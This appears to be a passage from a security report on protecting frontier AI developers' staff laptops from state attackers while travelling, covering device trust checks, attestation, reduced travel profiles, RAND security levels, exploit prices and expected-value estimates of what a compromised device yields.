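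The policy engine can also take past behaviour into account. In an example from Rose and colleagues, the system raises an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100.

Google's system is an early, well-documented example. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google gave each device a trust tier and each internal system a minimum tier for access. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security updates and consistent records from every source. A laptop missing a minor update could drop to a middle tier. One with a reported infection might reach only the services needed to repair it, and Google could block a stolen one from everything. Google started with four tiers and found that more tiers allowed finer control but confused people (Google, 2019).

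A change in a device's tier usually took effect in less than a second. If an engineer calls from the airport to report that an officer took her laptop away for an hour, a company with such a system can cut off the laptop's access while she is still on the phone.

NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available products, so a company no longer has to design all this itself.

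RAND introduces most of these measures at ISL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for attribute-based access control, which requires a person to have the right combination of role, project, location and device posture to open a given piece of research. They also want the company to manage disk encryption centrally, and to be able to confirm that each device follows the rules and remotely destroy a lost laptop's encryption keys.

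RAND bars personal devices from any work on algorithmic insights at this level, even through a remote connection. Google instead grants access in tiers. According to SecurityWeek, an Android phone that Google fully manages can reach more sensitive data than an employee's own phone with a separate work profile. The two positions are compatible because RAND's ban covers only a company's research secrets, while Google's tiers cover all of its work.

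A device check might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when two employee devices had not yet received settings that would have stopped a malicious download. If OpenAI had required those settings for access to code, neither device could have opened the repositories until it had them.

### Can the company trust what the laptop reports?

Much of the information in a posture check comes from software on the laptop, so an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to make that software report a healthy machine.

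Google made false reports harder to sustain by comparing data from more than 15 sources, some of which, such as network scanners, did not run on the device. It reassessed any device that stopped sending updates. It also gave each device a certificate. If the same certificate turned up on a second machine, the system detected that the other details didn't match and lowered the tier.

Hardware can provide stronger evidence through a process called attestation. As the laptop starts, each piece of start-up software takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and the security chip stores the fingerprints where malware that arrives later can't rewrite them. When the laptop connects, the chip signs the fingerprints together with a new random number from the company's server, so that an old report can't be reused. The server then compares the fingerprints with those of approved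 software.

But the record covers only how the laptop started, so it doesn't reveal a malicious program that the engineer opened later, or an intruder who exploited a flaw in approved software, since that software has the correct fingerprint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't specify whether hardware has to sign the evidence at ISL3. At ISL4, they want hardware to enforce the most critical functions and no longer accept software assurances for them.

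| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management and encryption status | A personal or badly configured laptop | Malware on a well-configured one |
| Update level | A laptop with known weaknesses | An attack through an unknown weakness |
| Security software's alerts | Familiar malware or odd behaviour | Malware it doesn't recognise, as at CircleCI |
| No contact from the laptop | Disabled management software | Nothing certain, since the laptop may just be on a plane |
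| Network location | A copied credential in use elsewhere | Use through the engineer's own laptop |
| Signed start-up record | Altered start-up software | Anything that began after start-up |
| Pattern of access | Bulk copying or unusual files | Slow reading of her usual files |
| Physical inspection | Added hardware, altered firmware | A copy of the disk that someone has already taken |

None of these signals is likely to reveal a one-time copy of the disk. If a border officer copies a readable disk and returns the laptop unchanged, the laptop will pass every later check.

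Passing a check is therefore only mild reassurance. In an example with invented numbers, a company's staff bring back 2,000 laptops from trips in a year, and ten are compromised. The check flags four of those ten, along with 5 per cent of the clean laptops, or about 100, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged laptops are compromised. The other six compromised laptops pass, and the chance that a laptop is compromised falls from 0.5 per cent before the check to about 0.3 per cent once it has passed.

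The check still makes an intruder's job harder and keeps poorly maintained laptops away from research. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with an employee's valid credentials and company device may reach whatever that employee can.

### What can a traveller leave behind?

The simplest measure is to remove local copies. Deleting files before a flight is unreliable, because the engineer will miss some and her email and chat programs may download others again. A separate travel laptop that has never held research is safer. It holds only what she needs for the trip and whatever she saves while away, though she may not be able to work on the plane. Removing local files doesn't protect the servers the laptop can reach.

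If the engineer needs to work with research while abroad, her employer can give her a remote workspace. The programs and files stay on a company server, and her laptop receives a picture of the screen and sends back her typing. A disk copied at the border then contains no research, although it may contain credentials for the workspace. RAND's ISL3 limits on copying text and capturing screens also apply to these remote connections.

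An intruder on the laptop or a camera in the room can still see whatever is on the screen. If the engineer views 300 screens of code a day at 50 lines each, that exposes at most 15,000 lines a day, or 75,000 over five days. This is less than 1 per cent of a repository with 10 million lines, though it is the code she chose to read. An intruder who can operate the workspace himself can also open files she doesn't, so the company also has to limit what the workspace can reach and look for unusual activity.

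An attacker can also simply read the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments at 46 companies in 2016 in which testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and took less than 15 minutes in about half. In an airport lounge, a privacy filter would stop most casual onlookers.

RAND's ISL3 also includes just-in-time access, which limits how long an engineer holds powerful permissions. If she needs two grants of two hours each during a five-day trip, she holds the permissions for four hours instead of 120, a cut of 97 per cent. An intruder on her laptop can still use the permissions during those hours. The intruder could also request a grant, and a colleague in another time zone might approve it without calling her.

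The broadest measure is a separate account with fewer privileges for the trip. It might give access to email, a calendar and a few chat channels but not to code or internal search. The company also has to suspend the engineer's usual account, because otherwise an attacker who learns her password or finds an old key may still be able to use it.

Even with reduced access, an intruder could use the account to pose as the engineer and ask a colleague for a file that the account can't open. The company can reduce this risk by telling her team that she is on a travel account and should not receive code or research through it.

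### One trip, two profiles

A researcher flies abroad for a five-day conference, and on the first evening a state gains lasting control of her laptop. The table compares what the state gets if she took her normal laptop and account with what it gets if she took ones with reduced access. All the numbers are invented.

| | Normal profile | Reduced profile |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the laptop | Two repositories, 600 documents and old email | Her slides and 25 documents |
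| Code on servers | 300 repositories | None |
| Research documents on servers | 20,000, with a search tool | None |
| Messages | Five years of email and 200 chat channels | That week's email and four channels |
| Credentials | Sign-in session, SSH key and coding agent's tokens | A session for the travel account |
| Model weights | No copy, but possible misuse of her server permissions | No copy and no server permissions |
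| Screen | Whatever research she works on | Her slides, the 25 documents and that week's messages |
| Microphone | Conversations near the laptop | The same conversations |
| Contacts | Most people she has worked with | People she writes to that week |
| Duration | Until someone finds the intruder | Five days, if the company then retires the laptop |

The state gets 25 documents instead of more than 20,000, a fall of over 99 per cent. The value falls somewhat less, because she chose the 25 for their relevance to current work. If each is worth 20 times as much as an average document, the 25 are worth as much as 500 average ones, or about 2.5 per cent of the collection.

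The last row may matter most, because a normal laptop goes back to the office with the intruder still on it. If nobody finds him for two months after the researcher returns, he has about 65 days of access instead of five, including days when she works on research she would never have opened in a hotel. A company loses much of this benefit if it reconnects the travel laptop to its ordinary network. It should wipe or replace the laptop and reset any password the researcher typed on it.

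The reduced profile protects less if the engineer brings her own phone, which may hold years of private messages and contacts. A travel phone would help, but she would probably want her usual messaging apps on it, and some of them would copy her old conversations onto it.

An exception to the reduced access also changes the yield. If the engineer finds an error in her talk and the company gives her four hours of access to one repository, the intruder may copy that repository, but not the other 299. The company could keep exceptions from piling up by giving each one an owner and an expiry date. Google did this for exceptions to its network rules in BeyondCorp, according to Osborn and colleagues.

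### How far does RAND go?

The table shows the rules that matter most for travel, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set them out. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Devices | Work away from the office | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Company devices only, with periodic deep inspection of the most sensitive | Allowed, subject to access rules | No specific rule added |
| ISL4 | Phones in a hardened mode with fewer features | Only from a few approved, fixed offices | Restrictions and advance approval, especially for high-risk destinations |
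| ISL5 | No new device rule | No remote work on algorithmic insights | Security review and senior approval for high-risk trips, with some trips banned |

A deep inspection at ISL3 covers a device's settings and firmware, the built-in software that starts it. Inspectors sometimes take the device apart to look for a hidden radio, storage chip or keystroke recorder. RAND describes these inspections as periodic and doesn't tie them to travel, but a laptop that has just returned from a high-risk country is an obvious candidate.

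ISL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders (OC3), so a company that follows it fully may still fail to stop a state running an OC4 operation against a traveller. At ISL4, RAND bans access to protected research from hotels and shared workspaces, even over a secure connection, rather than relying on making the laptop safe enough. A researcher visiting London could perhaps use an approved company office there, but she couldn't continue her work in her hotel room.

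The reduced profile in the example is close to this ISL4 rule, applied to one person for one week. A developer could adopt it without the rest of ISL4, which includes isolated networks and rooms that block radio signals, and still remove much of what a state could gain from her laptop.

ISL5 is much stricter. Staff can discuss the most sensitive insights only in approved secure places, so not over dinner at a conference. Some may have to live at or beside the site.

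### Is the cost to research justified?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that measures likely to seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture were "highly controversial" among the experts who advised RAND. The experts generally agreed that strong security would be disruptive and that the threat called for it, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

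A rough calculation shows what that depends on. A reduced profile pays for itself if the chance that a state compromises the laptop on a given trip is higher than:

break-even chance = cost of the reduced profile ÷ loss it would prevent

| Cost per trip | Loss prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $5,000 | $1 million | 1 in 200 |
| $500,000 | $50 million | 1 in 100 |

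The first two rows assume that the precautions require a spare laptop and a day or two of lost work. The third assumes that they also delay an expensive project because the researcher can't fix a problem from abroad. No public data shows how often states compromise travelling researchers' laptops, so nobody can say whether the risk on a typical trip is above or below these thresholds. But if a researcher has broad access to valuable work, precautions that require only a spare laptop and a day or two are worthwhile even if compromise is very rare. The company may gain almost nothing from them if the researcher's account gives little access.

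People's reactions to the travel rules can make the rules more expensive or undo their benefit. A researcher who can't open a file in her hotel may ask a colleague to send it through a private messaging app, which puts it on a phone that the company doesn't control. A remote workspace is slower and more expensive to run than a ban, but it gives her an approved way to finish the work.

Travel bans are harder to justify for most staff. Researchers learn at conferences and find collaborators and future colleagues there, so a ban would lose the company some of that. Researchers may also leave for a competitor with looser rules, taking what they remember with them.

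## What is one device worth to a state attacker in total?

A developer can't give every employee a spare laptop, a travel account and a deep inspection after each trip, so it has to choose whose devices to protect first. To choose well, it needs a rough way to estimate the total value of the code, credentials, weights and contacts a state might get from a device, and to compare that value with the cost of the attack.

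The standard method is expected value. For each kind of yield, multiply the chance that the state obtains it by what it would be worth to that state, add up the results and subtract the costs:

expected value = sum of (chance × value) − cost of the operation − (chance of discovery × cost of discovery)

A device's value has to be estimated for a particular state, because states differ in what they can use. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) similarly argues that a software flaw has no price of its own, only the payoff a specific buyer expects from it, less the costs of finding it, maintaining it, risking exposure and losing it over time.

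The total is easy to overestimate. A key to a repository is worth what the repository contains, so counting both the key and the code counts the same gain twice. Stealing a method that the state could read in a paper next week gives it only a week's head start.

### What does the attack cost?

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and some brokers publish the prices they offer for exploits. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares price lists available in early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone that works without any action by the owner, and $5 million for the Android equivalent. Its top offer in 2024 was $9 million, for attacks that arrive by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. CERT-EU's *Android exploits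 commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) put the top price for an Android attack at $2.5 million, from another broker, Zerodium.

Other ways into a developer's network cost less than an attack on an engineer's phone. Crowdfense offered $1 million for a comparable attack on Windows and at most $100,000 for one on a company's firewall or router. A state that only wants a foothold in the network may therefore choose not to target a phone.

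An iPhone attack at Crowdfense's price would use 50 to 70 per cent of RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation. States that can run more than 100 such operations a year are unlikely to pay the list price every time.

An exploit's price can be far higher than the cost of each attack, mainly because a state can reuse the exploit. Calcalist's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* reports that customers of NSO, an Israeli spyware company, used a single WhatsApp flaw against 1,223 targets. If a state bought an exploit for $7 million and used it that many times, each use would cost less than $6,000. RAND warned in 2024 against treating the price of an exploit, such as $500,000 for one that attacks a web browser, as the cost of an attack.

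NSO's prices are a better guide to the cost of watching one phone. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to an NSO executive, between 2018 and 2020 the company charged European governments a standard $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million to $2 million to reach phones abroad. That comes to between $530,000 and $600,000 for each device hacked at any one time. A customer that moved on to new people once it had what it wanted would pay less per person.

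A list price is also only an offer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks broker lists below leaked documents, government disclosures and well-sourced journalism as evidence of what buyers paid. Its example is a $20 million offer from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. When Operation Zero bought eight hacking tools from Peter Williams, an executive at the US defence contractor Trenchant, the contracts came to $4 million, or $500,000 per tool, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The prices differ partly because Williams sold components rather than complete attacks, according to prosecutors. List prices can also be lower than what brokers pay. Operation Zero's chief executive has said that his rivals probably pay more than their public lists show, SecurityWeek reports.

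Brokers pay mostly for keeping a flaw secret. TrendAI runs contests whose organisers pass the flaws to the manufacturer for repair, and it found that Crowdfense offered 20 to 40 times as much for phone attacks as TrendAI's own prizes. OpenAI likewise offers at most $172,000 for exceptional reports of flaws in its own systems, according to a November 2026 post that Mediafax reproduces.

Each operation puts that secrecy at risk. If a phone maker discovers the exploit, it can fix the flaw, and the state can then no longer use the exploit against its other targets. Governments may also retaliate, as the United States did when it acted against a Russian exploit broker on the day of Williams's sentencing. A state already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from retaliation than one that hopes to host a developer's data centres.

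A state with physical access to the phone at a border may not need a remote attack. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists $900,000 for the security company Azimuth's work in the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI already had the gunman's iPhone. A government with its own specialists would pay even less.

These prices may not hold for long. Google Cloud expects attackers to use AI to find flaws and build exploits faster, and defenders to use it to find and fix flaws sooner. A larger supply would make exploits cheaper, but if each one worked for weeks instead of a year, the cost of each use could still rise.

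### Three roles under two regimes

The next table rates what a state could expect to gain from three people's laptops. The product engineer builds the services that customers use, the pretraining researcher works on the main training of new models, and the infrastructure administrator looks after servers, accounts and permissions. Each travels with bearer credentials and local copies of their work under the ordinary regime, and with hardware-bound credentials and the limited travel profile under the reduced regime.

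The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They assume that the attacker is a state that trains its own large models, and that it keeps access to the laptop throughout a five-day trip. Each rating combines chance and value, so a small chance of something extremely valuable can be rated medium. "Further access" means getting into other systems or getting back in after the trip.

| Role | Regime | Know-how | Further access | Model weights | Contacts and conversations |
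|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Ordinary | Medium | Medium | Very low | Medium |
| Product engineer | Reduced | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Pretraining researcher | Ordinary | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Pretraining researcher | Reduced | Low | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Infrastructure administrator | Ordinary | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Infrastructure administrator | Reduced | Very low | Low | Very low | Low |

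The researcher's ordinary laptop rates high for know-how because it gives access to the methods a rival most lacks. Developers guard these methods closely, even from outsiders they trust. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures, which it thought likely to leak. The product engineer's device rates medium because a typical engineer may be able to read a broad shared repository but not the restricted ones, as OpenAI's staff described. The administrator's device also rates medium because its permissions may reach further, but an intruder who used them to read research files would look out of place.

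Under the reduced regime, the engineer's and the administrator's devices hold almost no research and can't reach any, so their value to a state attacker falls to very low. The value of the researcher's device falls only to low, because the slides on the laptop and the conversations around it still concern current work.

As a route to further access, the administrator's ordinary laptop rates high because an intruder could use it to create accounts and change permissions, as the intruder at CircleCI created tokens. The engineer's and researcher's laptops rate medium. Their keys open less, but the code they give access to may contain more keys and may help an intruder find new flaws. Google Cloud describes a 2025 espionage campaign, which it links to China, in which the stolen data could be used to find such flaws. Bound credentials and a travel account reduce the engineer's and researcher's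 ratings to very low. The administrator's rating drops only to low, because a company with a broken system is more likely to grant an exception to the person who can repair it.

The product engineer rates very low for weights under both regimes, having no permission to copy them. Under the ordinary regime, the researcher rates low, since someone who trains models may be able to run code beside the weights but not take them out. The administrator rates medium under that regime because an administrator may be able to change the controls. An attacker would probably have only a small chance of getting past the second approver, the egress limits and the monitoring, but nothing else in the table is worth as much. All three rate very low under the reduced regime because a travel account has no server permissions.

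The researcher's ordinary laptop rates high for contacts because it can show who is working on unreleased models, at this developer and sometimes at others. The engineer's and administrator's laptops rate medium because their contacts are useful mainly for finding a better target. Reduced profiles hide old messages, which lowers the engineer's and administrator's ratings to low. The researcher's rating falls only to medium because the laptop's microphone may pick up other researchers at a conference. If any of the three brings a personal phone and the state gets into that as well, that person's rating for contacts returns to its ordinary level.

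### How much money is that?

Of the things a compromised device could yield, only know-how can be given even a rough dollar value. Published research provides a rate of progress, and RAND provides a budget for the operation. No source estimates the dollar value of a contact map or the probability that an administrator's laptop would lead to the model weights.

Suppose that the state plans to spend $1 billion on training and that the researcher's laptop would give it one month of usable know-how, worth about $96 million at threefold yearly progress. Suppose also that it has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining this, spends RAND's full $10 million, and has a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that would cost it $20 million. The training budget, the month and the last three figures apart from RAND's are invented. The expected value is:

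(0.5 × $96 million) − $10 million − (0.2 × $20 million) = $34 million

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | $34 million |
| The state's training budget is $10 billion | $466 million |
| The state's training budget is $100 million | −$9 million |
| The laptop gives three months of know-how | $144 million |
| The laptop gives five days of know-how | −$7 million |
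| The chance of obtaining it is 90 per cent | $72 million |
| The chance of obtaining it is 10 per cent | −$4 million |
| Progress is sixfold a year | $66 million |
| The operation costs $600,000 | $43 million |
| There is no risk of discovery | $38 million |

The state's training budget affects the result most, but that budget is the same whichever employee the state attacks. Among the factors that vary by employee, the amount of usable know-how matters most. Exploit prices matter little. Cutting the cost of the operation from $10 million to $600,000 adds only about $9 million to the result, and at the original cost the state breaks even if the laptop gives it about nine days of know-how.

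A reduced travel profile can therefore make an expensive operation unprofitable. If it leaves 2.5 per cent of the know-how, as in the earlier 25-document example, the expected gain falls to $1.2 million and the state loses almost $13 million on the operation. But a state that can take the laptop aside at its own airport might spend $500,000, have little fear of discovery, and still come out $700,000 ahead. The profile would not deter that state, but it would greatly reduce what the state took.

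### Could the state get the same knowledge elsewhere?

A state has several other ways to learn what a frontier developer knows, and the device is worth only what it adds to them.

The most obvious alternative to compromising a device is to hire people. A researcher who changes employer can explain why a method works and what problems to expect, while stolen files often don't. Hiring is legal as long as the new employee brings no secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of threats in 2026, mainly because a person can pass on an insight by explaining it. But nobody can memorise a whole training pipeline, and a former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, while a current employee's laptop would show what has changed since.

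A recruited insider can both supply files and explain them. Williams stole eight components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and his contracts included payments for follow-on support, which a stolen laptop can't provide. His employer lost $35 million, nearly nine times what the contracts were worth, so an insider's price is a poor guide to the damage. But an insider has to be willing, and may lose his nerve, cheat his buyer or confess. A state that compromises an engineer's laptop doesn't need her agreement, and she may have nothing to confess. It can also choose her for what she knows, instead of being limited to people who are short of money or angry with a manager.

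A state can copy much of a model's ability through its public interface, a method called distillation, without a spy or a break-in. It may also learn something about the design, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer an architecture from a model's answers and how quickly it gives them. RAND cites the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. But a subtle improvement in training may leave no visible trace, and a state can't query an unreleased model this way. The developer can also watch for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts.

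A state attacker can read published research for free and with no risk of discovery, but the research usually comes out late and rarely shows which ideas a frontier developer found worth using.

A compromised device therefore adds most when it gives access to current, unreleased work that is too large to remember and hard to detect from outside the company. It adds little if the engineer works on features that anyone can see in the finished product, or if the state has just hired half her team.

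A state's other sources can also make a device more valuable. A state that has hired one of the developer's former researchers can ask him to explain notes stolen from the device, and can use the notes to check whether he is telling the truth. Subtracting everything the state could learn elsewhere from the device's value would miss this benefit.

### Are these estimates falsely precise?

RAND deliberately doesn't put a value on the theft of particular insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that some forecasters have tried, but leave each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. This is reasonable, because the value depends on who steals the insight, how soon others would have discovered it and how the field develops, all of which are uncertain.

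The example above supports their caution, since reasonable changes to one assumption move the result from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $466 million. A board that sees "$34 million" on a slide may not remember that range.

But a developer can decide whom to protect first without an accurate dollar figure. If a product engineer's laptop would give a state a quarter as much know-how as a pretraining researcher's, the researcher's know-how would be worth four times as much whether a month of know-how is worth $10 million or $500 million. Only an error about what each person can access could change their order, and the developer can check that in its own access records.

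The comparison between the researcher and the administrator is much less stable because it depends on the weights. Suppose the researcher's laptop has an expected yield of $48 million, as in the example, the administrator's offers half as much know-how, or $24 million, and the weights are worth $1 billion to the state. If the administrator's laptop has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the weights, its total is $34 million and the researcher's laptop is worth more. At 5 per cent, its total is $74 million and the administrator's is worth more. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the chance is 1 per cent or 5 per cent, and the company may not be able to either.

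The ranking of controls has a similar weakness. Hardware-bound credentials protect an engineer all year, while a reduced travel profile protects her only on trips. Suppose she travels 15 days a year, binding prevents half of the expected loss every day, and the travel profile prevents nearly all of it on travel days. The travel profile then prevents more loss over the year only if a day abroad is at least 23 times as dangerous as a day at home. That could be true in a country whose intelligence service wants her laptop but false in most others, so a company that can adopt only one control might reasonably choose based on the destination.

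A company also can't use a ranking to decide how much to spend. If the total risk is small, an expensive control may not be worth buying even for the most exposed researcher, and deciding that requires the dollar figures that RAND declines to give.

### Does one device ever suffice?

Many security engineers would object to valuing a single device, because a serious theft seldom depends on just one. The LastPass attackers had to compromise two computers, and RAND expects a real operation to combine several techniques. In its 2024 ratings, RAND allows for this by counting an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if that attack alone can't reach them.

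The objection is weak for know-how or contacts, because part of a repository or one person's messages can be useful by themselves. It is much stronger for weights. Suppose a state needs an administrator's laptop, a colleague's approval and a way past the egress limit to copy the weights, and has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting each. Its chance of getting all three is 0.8 per cent, rising to 4 per cent once it has the laptop. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, the laptop adds $32 million in expected value, although the state still has a 96 per cent chance of failing.

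The same laptop would be worth far more, $800 million, to a state that already had the other two, because it would raise the chance of success from 20 per cent to certainty. A developer can't normally see how much of the route a state has already secured, so when an administrator loses a laptop, it should be slow to dismiss the loss by assuming that the remaining controls would hold.
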